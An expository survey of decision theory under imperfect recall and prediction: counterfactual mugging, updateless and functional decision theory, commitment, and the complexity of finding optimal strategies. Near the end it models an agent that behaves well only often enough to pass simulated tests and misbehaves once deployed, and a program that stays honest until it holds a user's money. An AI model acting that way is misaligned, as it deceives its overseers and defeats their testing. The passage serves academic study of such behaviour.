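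One can object that both puzzles are about what to believe. The physicists want to know which universe they live in, and it helps them little to hear that a philosopher's bets depend on whom he cares about. Armstrong answers that the usual arguments for one probability over another fail here. Long-run frequencies support thirding if one counts wakings and halving if one counts experiments, and Dutch book arguments favour neither until one specifies how much the copies value each other. He infers that probability is the wrong tool for such cases. A believer in self-locating probabilities can accept everything he proves about choices but reject that inference, as *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* does by looking outside decision theory for the justification of these beliefs.

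### Selves who want different things

Armstrong's commitment principle makes an exception for a later self with different preferences. An ordinary person can have such a self without copying or amnesia. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained many lapses of self-control by the way people discount delayed rewards. In a simple version of his model, a reward of size $A$ that is $D$ days away has a present value of $A/(1+D)$.

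Suppose a person faces the same choice three times, ten days apart: take a reward of 55 at once, or wait a day and get 100. When a choice is ten days off, she values the two rewards at 5 and 8.3, so she plans to wait. When it arrives, she values them at 55 and 50, and takes the smaller one. At the first choice, she values her possible plans as follows:

| Plan | Value at the first choice |
|---|---|
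| Take 55 every time | 62.6 |
| Wait every time | 62.9 |
| Take 55 now, wait at the later choices | 67.9 |

She would most like to give in today and be patient afterwards. When the second choice arrives, she will again want to give in and be patient later. Her selves agree on how much a reward is worth at any given delay, but they face the same reward at different delays, so their preferences conflict as the two nationalists' do.

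Strotz treated a person as a series of selves and described two ways the present self can plan for what the later ones will do. It can bind them, as Ulysses does. If it can't, it can choose the best plan that they will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. The last self will take the 55. If no self's choice affects another's, the other two will also take the 55, and the first self gets 62.6, though it would slightly prefer that all three wait.

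Ainslie thought that people can do better through a kind of bargaining among their selves. A person may treat today's choice as a precedent, expecting that if she gives in now, she will give in next time too. She then compares 62.6 for giving in every time with 62.9 for waiting every time, and waits. The bargain is fragile because each self would most like to be the only one to give in. It also fails near the end of a fixed series. With two choices left, giving in both times is worth 60 and waiting both times is worth 58.3.

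Whole-strategy optimisation can't settle this conflict, because the selves want to maximise different quantities. A planner ten days before the first choice would have her wait all three times. The self at the first choice would make one exception, and the self at the second would make a different one. Adding up their valuations would produce a single ranking, but someone would first have to decide how much each self should count. Similarly, an agent about to be divided into selfish copies may want them to share money, since it can't favour one of them yet, while the copy that ends up with the money may want to keep it. Binding the copies in advance puts the original's preferences ahead of theirs, just as tying Ulysses to the mast puts his earlier preferences ahead of the ones he has when he hears the sirens.

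## Acting for a counterpart in a branch that did not happen

Two counterparts can want the same things and still disagree about what to do if one learns that the other's circumstances never came about. Nesov's 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* gives an example. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $10. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $100, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay after tails. The agent knew nothing about the game until after the toss, and it will never meet Omega again.

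Before the toss, a strategy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45, and refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying costs it $10 and brings no benefit. Nesov's sums were $100 and $10,000, which make the strategy of paying worth $4,950. A commenter on his post traced the idea to an earlier version by someone named Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007.

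Nesov rules out two easy reasons to pay. The agent can't have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses, because it had no warning. It also can't pay for the sake of other versions of itself in a branching quantum universe, because Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches.

An agent that updates on the coin landing tails refuses to pay under both CDT and EDT. Paying causes it to lose $10 and, given tails, isn't evidence of any reward. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box can still expect to find the million inside. Here, the agent could have received the $100 only if the coin had landed heads, and it knows the coin landed tails.

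### How updating gives the branches different goals

Before the toss, the agent gives each branch a weight of ½. If it sees tails and updates, it gives heads a weight of 0 and tails a weight of 1. A counterpart that saw heads and updated would do the reverse. The two still have the same preferences over outcomes, but each now maximises a different quantity, so they are no longer a team with a shared payoff.

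The conflict is easier to see if both counterparts have a choice. Suppose Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the other result:

| | Would pay after tails | Would refuse after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay after heads | Heads: $90; tails: $90 | Heads: −$10; tails: $100 |
| Would refuse after heads | Heads: $100; tails: −$10 | Heads: $0; tails: $0 |

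If the agent updates on how the coin landed, its versions in the two branches face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under CDT both refuse to pay, so the agent gets nothing however the coin lands. An agent that keeps both branches weighted at ½ compares average payoffs, which are $90 for paying in both branches, $45 for paying in either one alone, and $0 for paying in neither. It therefore pays in both and is certain to end up with $90.

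This looks like a strong argument for not updating, since the agent that pays is richer in the branch that actually happens, but an agent that updates and follows EDT might also pay. If it thinks it would answer the same way after either result, paying is evidence that it will get the $100. Making the price $20 after tails and $10 after heads weakens this link between its answers, because the agent can no longer assume they would match. In Nesov's original game, such a link couldn't help, since the agent has a choice only in the tails branch.

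### Setting one fact aside

Nesov describes how an agent can reach the joint strategy without having planned it in advance. The two counterparts in his game know all the same things except how the coin landed. The agent sets the coin result aside and uses their shared knowledge to work out which strategy is best for both of them. It then applies that strategy to the coin result to get its action, which is to pay. UDT1.1 treats all the agent's observations this way at once.

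This differs from keeping a promise, because the agent need not have known about the game before the toss, or even have existed then. It only needs to share enough knowledge with its counterpart now for both to do the same calculation. The agent doesn't have to forget the result either, since it needs the result to carry out the strategy.

It is less clear what knowledge the agent should set aside if a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Suppose the millionth digit of pi decides which of two machines with unrelated goals will control the universe. The winner can keep control and make 10¹⁰ of the things it wants, or hand over control so that the loser can make 10²⁰ of the things the loser wants. Nesov's first answer was that the winner should keep control, because the digit is shared knowledge that both machines can work out and have no reason to set aside.

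But a machine that could rewrite itself before working out the digit would choose to become one that hands over control, since an even chance of 10²⁰ is better than an even chance of 10¹⁰. Dai, who had posed the problem, used this to challenge Nesov's answer. Nesov withdrew it, changed his mind more than once, and finally said he no longer knew how to make such decisions. Dai said he was in a similar position. Setting knowledge aside is straightforward once the agent knows what to set aside, but neither of them had a rule for deciding that.

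### The argument for paying

The case for paying after tails has three premises:

1. Judged ex ante, the strategy of paying is the best one.
2. The ex ante standpoint is the right one from which to judge strategies, even for an agent that knows how the coin landed.
3. An action is rational if the best strategy prescribes it.

Together, these premises imply that the agent should hand over the $10, so people can refuse to pay for different reasons, depending on which premise they reject.

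### Is paying the best strategy?

If Omega predicts correctly with probability $q$, whether the agent would pay or refuse, paying is worth $50q-5$ and refusing is worth $50(1-q)$. Paying is better whenever $q$ is above 0.55, so Omega's predictions don't need to be perfect.

Whether other predictors exist matters more, because no strategy is best against every predictor that might exist. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined one called No-mega, who makes no requests but rewards anybody who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose No-mega's reward is $100, and the agent will meet No-mega with probability $p$ and otherwise play Omega's game. Paying is then worth $45(1-p)$ and refusing is worth $100p$, so paying is better only if $p$ is below 9/29, or about 0.31.

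A natural reply is that an agent talking to Omega has excellent evidence that Omega exists and no evidence for No-mega. Another commenter objected that this reply updates on meeting Omega but ignores the coin landing tails. If the agent may take account of the first observation, it is unclear why it may not take account of the second.

Defenders of paying can answer this without relying on updating. A strategy can specify what to do if Omega appears, and its value depends on how likely Omega's appearance was beforehand, compared with the chance that a No-mega was watching. For every hidden predictor that rewards refusing, one can imagine another that rewards paying, and the two roughly cancel out. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes a prior on which the two kinds of hidden predictor are about equally likely.

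Other commenters imagined a version with higher stakes, in which Omega would have revealed how to build safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but now asks the agent to murder fifteen people. One reply was that such an agent is more likely to have gone insane than to be facing an honest Omega. A strategy of obeying such requests would also apply to everyone who only imagines receiving them, so it may be terrible even when judged before the coin toss.

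### Which earlier standpoint, and whose prior?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another LessWrong post, examines where the probability of ½ comes from. The agent hears about the game and the result together, so there was never a time when it knew the rules but not how the coin landed. To see paying as worth $45, it has to imagine knowing everything it knows now except the result.

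Nothing in the calculation explains why the agent should stop there. If it also sets aside its knowledge that Omega exists, the value of paying depends on its guesses about which predictors it might meet. If it goes back to childhood, it may bind itself to beliefs it has since abandoned for good reasons. If it goes back to before it knew any mathematics, it may not be able to evaluate a strategy at all.

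Under Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory, an agent should perform the act prescribed by the complete strategy that looks best according to the agent's initial credences, meaning its degrees of belief before it has any evidence. This gives a principled answer to how far back an agent should go in its beliefs when judging strategies, but leaves open which initial credences are reasonable. The proposal is close to UDT1.1, though it comes from the academic debate about binding.

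That question matters more for an updateless agent than for an ordinary one. People with different priors often come to agree as they gather the same evidence, so a poor prior may do little lasting harm to someone who updates. An updateless agent can't count on this, because no observation reduces the weight it gives to a branch that its present choice affects.

The early standpoint has some attractions that don't depend on paying for nothing. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $10,000. A reliable predictor finds out whether there are termites and sends a letter asking for $100 if either the house has termites or the owner will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An owner who follows EDT pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites and is therefore much better news than refusing. But a strategy of paying costs 0.99 ×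 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = $199 on average, while a strategy of refusing costs $100. Paying has no effect on the termites and only attracts letters. An owner who follows CDT also refuses, even after updating, so the case supports the early standpoint against EDT but not against CDT.

It is still puzzling why an agent should care about a branch it knows doesn't exist. One can picture its motives in three ways. It may believe that all possible worlds are equally real, so that paying helps somebody in the heads branch. It may believe that only one world is real but still care about the others. Or it may care only about doing the right thing in the actual world, where the right act is the one that maximises a function that was fixed when the agent was built and covers both branches. An agent of this last kind doesn't feel that it loses anything by paying, because it only wanted to do the right thing.

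All three agents pay, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which picture is correct. *Another attempt to explain UDT* simply assumes that the decision affects both branches and that the branches have equal weight. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that decision theorists should state what they assume about reality, and Dai replied that his first post on UDT had done so. Someone who doesn't believe the heads branch is real can still pay if they have one of the other motives. But then the argument doesn't show that an agent without that motive is making a mistake.

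A commenter on Nesov's post tried to make the motive more familiar with an example. While you are out, a lottery company comes to your house with the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize, at $100 each. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel they owe Bob $100, even though they know the ticket lost. Others pointed out that you and Bob have a continuing friendship, and that he might have given you the prize whether or not you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. The example supports sharing the cost of a reasonable gamble made on your behalf, but Omega made no gamble for the agent and spent nothing.

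### Can a good strategy prescribe an irrational act?

Someone can accept that paying is the best strategy and still deny that it is rational to pay. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In one of his examples, a robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. He was rational to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is irrational. On this view, it is good to be the kind of agent that pays Omega, even though such an agent acts irrationally whenever it pays.

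The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a plan, it can be rational to carry it out. Much of the debate concerned Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you will be paid before the time comes to drink it and can keep the money even if you don't. Once paid, you seem to have no reason to drink. If you realize this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink.

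Gauthier held that a rational agent could form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it. In his later work, he said that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The toxin drinker passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. So does a traveller stranded in the desert who pays her rescuer once they reach town, if he stopped only because he predicted that she would pay. But an agent that pays Omega after tails is $10 worse off than if it had never planned to pay, so even Gauthier's later defence of keeping to plans does not support paying.

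In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), an agent chooses the best plan at the outset and later acts on it because it chose that plan, even if it would choose differently when starting afresh. It needs no contract or penalty to do so. Commenters on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 post by the researcher Martín Soto, disagree about what resoluteness involves. One notes that it sometimes seems to mean an ability to make commitments to oneself, and sometimes a sensitivity to the earlier stages of a sequence of choices.

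On either reading, a resolute agent needs an earlier stage at which it had a plan, or at least a choice to make. Nesov's agent had neither. These views therefore lead to different answers depending on when the agent learns the rules:

| View | Learns the rules before the toss | Learns the rules and the result together |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice, without any way to bind oneself | Refuses | Refuses |
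| Gauthier's later test | Refuses | Refuses |
| Resolute choice | Pays | Has no plan to keep |
| Cohesive choice and UDT1.1 | Pays | Pays |

### Rationality at a moment

In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Brian Hedden argues that what it is rational to do at a given moment depends only on one's mental states at that moment, so an earlier plan has no authority. On his view, a person's past and future selves have no special standing, and a series of rational choices can turn out badly, just as two people in the Prisoner's Dilemma can each choose rationally and both do badly.

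Schwarz's view that an agent controls only its present act supports a similar conclusion. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he tests it on a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An opaque box contains $100 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. A second, transparent box is empty in any case. After choosing one box or both, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. The combined payoffs are:

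| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on an accurate prediction | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on an inaccurate prediction | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on an accurate prediction | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on an inaccurate prediction | $175 | −$25 |

After choosing its boxes, an agent that trusts the predictor bets that the prediction was accurate. Whether it took one box or both, it would have been $50 better off making the other choice and the opposite bet, whatever the prediction was. Ahmed uses this against CDT. The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that one shouldn't choose an act when another is certain to do better, and he thinks the same principle should apply to a sequence of acts.

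Schwarz replies that, under the principle, an agent should make the most of the situation it is in, and this agent never gets to choose its boxes and its bet together.

This is a strong reply to the resolute chooser, who has to explain why yesterday's decision should count today. It is less effective against UDT1.1, because an updateless agent can evaluate every strategy from scratch at the moment of choice. The prior it uses is part of its present state of mind, so it need not defer to any past self. Hedden's principle alone doesn't settle whether the agent's present beliefs about which branch is actual must determine how much each branch counts. Ruling out paying requires a further principle about acting on what one knows.

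### Choosing a loss with open eyes

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill relies on the principle that an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed from ideas close to UDT, tells an agent to choose as though it were choosing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is used. MacAskill objects that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another.

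*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses his most vivid example. An agent must take one of two boxes: the right-hand one costs $100, and the left-hand one is free. Omega has put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one, and its predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see a bomb in the left-hand box. The agent is also the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict its actions again.

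FDT recommends taking the left-hand box, even though this means certain death. Judged in advance, a strategy of taking the left-hand box kills the agent with probability 10⁻²⁴, while taking the right-hand box always costs $100. The first strategy is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. But the agent looking at the bomb knows that it is in the one case in a trillion trillion. Paying Omega $10 has the same structure and is easier to accept mainly because the loss is small.

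In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticises functional decision theory (FDT) for judging an act by what would follow if FDT recommended it. Suppose you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and were certain never to be blackmailed again. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He acknowledges that neither side can prove its judgement of this case from neutral premises.

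His other example doesn't depend on that judgement. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. He ends up with a much worse life than if he had followed CDT. The example works because FDT takes into account how its recommendation would have affected the father's choice. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that evaluates only its own strategy, but the one about blackmail still does.

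Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. They may face less blackmail, but an agent that is already facing it does better by following CDT. He grants that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count both effects. But the engineer could change the agent's preferences instead of its decision theory. A CDT agent with enough pride to prefer exposing a blackmailer to paying one would refuse, and a CDT agent that would feel more than $10 worth of shame at refusing Omega would pay.

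### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Defenders of whole-strategy optimisation reply that agents can often choose how they will decide. If a CDT agent learns the rules before the toss and can rewrite its own program, it will turn itself into an agent that pays, because this causes an expected gain of $45. It would do the same before any game in which it foresaw that CDT would lead it away from the best strategy. A decision theory that recommends its own replacement seems flawed.

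Philosophers call a theory self-recommending if it permits an agent who uses it to choose a theory to choose that same theory. In the comments on Soto's post, Dai argues that sophisticated choice fails this test, since an agent that followed it would rewrite itself before hearing how the coin landed. Soto calls a theory dynamically stable if it leads to the same acts whether or not the agent can commit itself. A commenter thought this begged the question, because a sophisticated chooser who foresees that it won't pay makes no plan to pay and so never abandons one.

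The argument also applies only when Omega's prediction depends on what the agent is like after it rewrites itself. Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself on Monday. If Omega made its prediction from a scan taken on Sunday, rewriting can't affect that prediction, so the agent has no causal reason to start paying. Nesov's agent learns about the game only after the toss, when it is too late for rewriting to help. Rewriting therefore produces an agent that follows the best strategy given what it knew on Monday, not one that judges everything from a prior that precedes all evidence.

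Parfit's distinction still applies, since it can be rational to install a program whose later acts are irrational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes reading theories such as FDT as theories about commitment. On that reading, they needn't conflict with CDT, and an agent that sees the bomb without having committed beforehand may take the other box. This reading makes the theories easier to believe, but it gives up the claim that an agent caught by surprise should pay.

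### Doubts among the defenders

Dai wrote in 2023 that the line of thought behind UDT might be best understood as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, and he listed seven problems, most of which he considered wide open. They include how to choose when one's own calculations could have come out differently, and how humans, who can't read their own source code, should reason about choices linked to theirs.

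One of his problems undermines the argument from rewriting. Suppose most of a population follows UDT, a few members follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. Members meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If 10% follow CDT, a UDT agent that cooperates gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average. It would get only 1 if all UDT agents defected, so it cooperates. A CDT agent defects and gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average. It has no reason to become a UDT agent, because that would lower its average payoff by 1.

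A commenter replied that this is nothing special, since you always benefit when others wrongly believe that their choices are linked to yours. That explains the result, but the result is still a problem for the claim that any agent able to rewrite itself would choose to become updateless.

Soto's criticism concerns agents that are all updateless but start from different priors. Replying to Soto's post, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self must first decide which future actions should depend on which information. Letting an action depend on what others do helps the agent respond well, but also lets others exploit that response. Soto argues that no rule settles this trade-off for every prior.

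Two drivers are heading towards each other. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, they crash and get 0. Before learning anything about the other, each can commit to going straight whatever it later finds out. Suppose each believes that if it waits, the other will commit, and that if it commits, there is an even chance that the other will notice and swerve. Committing is then worth ½ × 4 = 2, while waiting and then swerving is worth 1, so both commit and they crash. Each has chosen the best strategy according to its own prior, but neither strategy allows the driver to swerve if it discovers that the other has also committed.

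More intelligence might not solve this. Soto compares the problem to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as one improves, because the copy improves too. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to gain at each other's expense. Researchers have explored partial commitments that an agent may revise when it discovers possibilities it had not considered, but Soto says these don't remove the trade-off.

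Another commenter proposed that an agent should update on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. It would pay Omega if the game depended on a coin toss, but refuse if the game depended on a digit of pi that it had calculated. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and the commenter was willing to accept the money it would lose in games based on mathematical facts. Soto doubts that calculation and observation can be sharply separated. He also sees no guarantee that other agents would adopt the same rule, since some may expect to gain by committing before they have thought things through. If one of the two drivers has done that, the other will work out that its opponent is committed, and swerve.

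## How hard it is to compute the best strategy

An agent that wants to commit before its rivals do has little time to look for a good strategy, and the number of strategies grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of five steps and makes one of two observations between steps. There are then 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 histories of observations after which it might have to act. A deterministic strategy assigns one of the two actions to each history, so there are $2^{31}$ strategies, or about 2.1 billion. With ten steps there are 1,023 histories, and the number of strategies has 308 digits. In general, with $|A|$ actions, $|O|$ observations and $n$ steps, the number of strategies is roughly $|A|^{(|O|^n)}$, and the exponent grows exponentially with $n$.

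In an ordinary problem, where the world reacts only to the actions the agent actually takes, the agent can work backwards from the last step and never has to go through this list. Even if it keeps a separate record of every sequence of its actions and observations, the five-step problem has only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 points at which to compare two actions.

Working backwards fails when the payoff can depend on the whole strategy. Suppose a predictor has picked one of the 2.1 billion strategies at random and pays a prize only to an agent that follows exactly that strategy. A strategy that differs from it after a single history earns nothing, even if that history never comes up. Testing a strategy therefore shows only whether that strategy wins, and the agent would have to test about a billion on average. No shortcut works in every environment, so a faster method has to use some known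 structure in how the payoff depends on the strategy.

### Turning a decision problem into algebra

When an agent is forgetful or has copies, the expected utility of a strategy is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, like the absent-minded driver's $4p-3p^2$. To find it, one multiplies together the probabilities along each possible course of events and the payoff at the end, then adds up the products.

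The translation also works in reverse. Take the polynomial

$$f(x,y)=x+2xy-3x^2y,$$

where $x$ and $y$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Let $x$ be the probability that an agent answers "yes" in a red room, and $y$ the probability that it does so in a blue room. It forgets each visit as soon as it leaves. Chance picks one line of this table, each with probability 1/3:

| Term | Rooms the agent visits | Payoff if it always answers "yes" |
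|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Red | 3 |
| $2xy$ | Red, blue | 6 |
| $-3x^2y$ | Red, red, blue | −9 |

A "no" ends the game with a payoff of 0. The payoffs are three times the coefficients because each line comes up with probability 1/3, so the agent's expected utility equals $f(x,y)$.

When an agent has two actions in an information set, a single number between 0 and 1 describes what it does there. Three actions require three probabilities that add up to 1, and the possible combinations form a triangle. Such a set of probability distributions is called a simplex. A complete strategy takes one point from the simplex of each information set, so finding the best strategy means maximizing a polynomial over a product of simplices. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show how to turn any such polynomial into a decision problem that is not much larger. A fast general method for finding the best strategy would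 therefore also be a fast method for maximizing these polynomials, and vice versa.

### Points that pass the first-order test

A strategy is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point, or KKT point, if no small shift of probability from one action to another would raise expected utility at first order, meaning in proportion to the size of the shift. Every maximum meets this condition, just as the ground at the highest permitted point on a smooth hill is either level or slopes upwards only towards places that are out of bounds.

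The polynomial $f$ has three KKT points:

| $x$ | $y$ | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.67 |

The first is the best strategy. An agent that starts by tossing a fair coin in each room and keeps making small improvements ends up at the second. There, raising $x$ has no first-order effect, and raising $y$ would help, but $y$ is already 1.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that the equilibria under CDT with thirding are exactly the KKT points of the ex ante problem. As in Beauty's case, comparing actions at a decision point amounts to comparing slopes of ex ante expected utility. An agent can therefore look for an equilibrium by gradient ascent, repeatedly taking a step in the direction in which expected utility rises fastest.

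A KKT point need not even be a local optimum. Suppose an agent can go left, go right or end the game at each of two decision points, which it can't tell apart. It gets 5 if it goes left and then right, and nothing otherwise. Always ending the game is a KKT point, because deviating at only one decision point gains nothing. But if the agent went left and right with probability $\varepsilon/2$ each, it would expect $5\varepsilon^2/4$. The KKT conditions are first-order, so they don't account for a gain that requires two deviations together.

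Every equilibrium under EDT with double halving is also an equilibrium under CDT with thirding. The EDT test is stricter because it also covers large changes to the probabilities in an information set. Below, the two kinds are called EDT equilibria and CDT equilibria.

### What is hard to find

Finding the best strategy can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Suppose a host has a list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away" and wants a guest list that satisfies them all. We can turn this into a decision problem in which chance picks one condition and someone asks the agent about the three people in it, one at a time. When asked about Ann, the agent doesn't know which condition chance has picked or what it has already answered. The agent gets 1 if its answers satisfy the condition and 0 otherwise.

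A deterministic strategy is then a guest list, and its expected utility is 1 only if the list satisfies every condition. If no such list exists, an agent can't reach 1 by randomising either. Computer scientists call this kind of puzzle 3SAT, and nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time. Tewolde and colleagues use the construction to prove that finding the best strategy is hard even when the agent has only two actions in each information set and never visits the same set twice.

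To compare the three kinds of solution, we need a few classes of problem. These descriptions are informal:

- P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains the questions where one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- ∃ℝ contains the questions that ask whether any real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities.
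- PLS contains searches for a solution that no single step improves, where the possible solutions form a finite network.
- CLS contains similar searches over a continuous space, such as those that gradient ascent carries out.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that some problems in NP, PLS and CLS have no polynomial-time solution. In their 2024 paper, Tewolde and colleagues bring together the results for a single agent, including earlier ones by other researchers:

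| | Exact | Tiny permitted error | Modest permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy: can the agent reach a given expected utility? | ∃ℝ-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium | Not classified | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | Not classified | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

A "tiny" error can shrink exponentially as the problem grows, whereas a "modest" one shrinks only polynomially. The results for EDT assume a fixed limit on the number of actions in each information set. Exact answers are also difficult because in some simple problems every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, which a computer can't write out in full.

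The permitted error affects how long the search for an equilibrium can take. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent improves its choice in one information set at a time, as long as it gains at least $\varepsilon$. It can make at most $1/\varepsilon$ improvements. That limit is 100 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, but $10^{30}$ if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-30}$. Finding the best strategy, however, stays NP-hard even with a fixed permitted error of nearly 1/8 of the payoff range.

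Finding a good equilibrium is also much harder than finding just any equilibrium. It is NP-hard to decide whether a problem has an equilibrium of either kind that reaches a given expected utility. Tewolde and colleagues show that an absentminded agent's own randomising can replace outside chance events, and that deciding how much an agent can achieve is hard even with no chance events and only one information set.

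These results raise the question of whether CDT is more suitable for agents with limited computing power. CDT equilibria are easier to find, but mainly because more strategies pass the test, including bad ones. An agent that settles for one may therefore save computation by giving up utility.

The problem is harder when the agent has an opponent. The forgetful footballer, who must choose the same direction twice to shoot successfully, has no equilibrium with the goalkeeper in which each plays a best strategy against the other. Deciding whether a game has such an equilibrium, even an approximate one, is complete for a complexity class believed to be harder than NP. CDT equilibria, by contrast, always exist, even with several players.

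### How much memory is worth

An agent that remembered everything would avoid most of these difficulties, because it could work backwards. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure how much utility it would gain. They define the "value of recall" as the utility an agent gets with perfect recall divided by the utility it gets without it. Perfect recall gives the agent no new information beyond what it would otherwise have forgotten.

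If the absent-minded driver remembered passing the first exit, he would get home every time, for a payoff of 4. Without that memory, his best plan is worth 4/3, so his value of recall, the ratio of the two payoffs, is 3. In the left-right problem, the agent can go right twice without remembering anything, so the value of recall is 1.

Berker and colleagues prove that, for a single agent using its best strategy, recall can help only if the problem involves absentmindedness or chance. They give an extreme example of each. In the first, an agent must go left $n/2$ times and then right $n/2$ times to win 1, but forgets everything after each move. With recall it always wins. Without recall it can do no better than toss a fair coin each time, so it wins with probability $2^{-n}$, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten moves. In the second, the agent sees one of $n$ actions, picked at random, and must copy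 it twice, but forgets it after the first time. It then has to guess, so its value of recall is $n$.

They also derive upper limits on the value of recall. For absentmindedness, the limit depends on how likely the agent is to reach a given outcome if it randomises in the proportions that outcome requires. The driver reaches home by driving on once and leaving once, so he tosses a fair coin at each exit and gets home with probability 1/4, for an expected payoff of 1. Aiming for the motel also gives him 1, because he can reach it for certain. His payoff is 4 with perfect recall and at least 1 without it, so his value of recall is at most 4/1 = 4, not far above the true value of 3. Calculating the value of recall exactly is NP-hard, because it requires the value of the best strategy.

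An agent can also do worse after gaining recall if it accepts any equilibrium instead of finding the best strategy. Better memory splits an information set into several, and the agent may have a bad plan for one it never reaches, like the plan to leave the umbrella at home after buying a forecast. Stricter equilibrium concepts, which also test the plan at unreached points, remove this problem when the agent gains perfect recall, but not always when its recall improves but remains imperfect.

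When there are other players, an agent's ability to remember can hurt everyone. In another example, Alice can hand her money to an investment program after a free trial. If the program can't tell whether the trial is over, it always behaves honestly, because cheating might get it caught during the trial, so Alice trusts it with her money. If it can remember the trial, it will behave honestly until it has her money and then take it. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, so both lose the gains they would have made.

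### Sixty-one test problems

Hardness results describe the worst cases. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of 61 problems of three kinds to find out how algorithms perform on other problems. Their decision trees range from 86 points to about 23 million.

In the 20 simulation problems, someone tests an agent in simulation, possibly several times and in several scenarios, and deploys it only if it behaves well. The agent can't tell a test from reality. Suppose it gets 10 for misbehaving once deployed and 1 for behaving well. Before deployment, there is a probability of 4/5 that it faces a test, and if it passes, a probability of 4/5 that it faces a second. If it behaves well with probability $g$, its expected utility is

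$$(0.2+0.16g+0.64g^2)(10-9g).$$

The first bracket is its chance of being deployed. Its best strategy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always misbehaving is a local optimum worth 2.

In the 23 detection problems, an agent searches a network for suitable people, such as blood donors, who tend to be connected to one another. To protect privacy, the agent remembers the suitable people it has found but must forget everyone else it has checked, so it may check the same unsuitable person again. The researchers generated the remaining 18 problems at random, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

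They compared eight algorithms. Gurobi, a commercial program, searches for the true optimum, and its answer is guaranteed to be optimal if it finishes. The other seven look for KKT points. Three are versions of gradient ascent, including AMSGrad, which adapts its step size. The other four are versions of regret matching, which had already worked well in poker. In each information set, regret matching keeps a running total for every action of how much better that action would have done than the agent's current mixture. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero, so an action that did badly early on can recover quickly.

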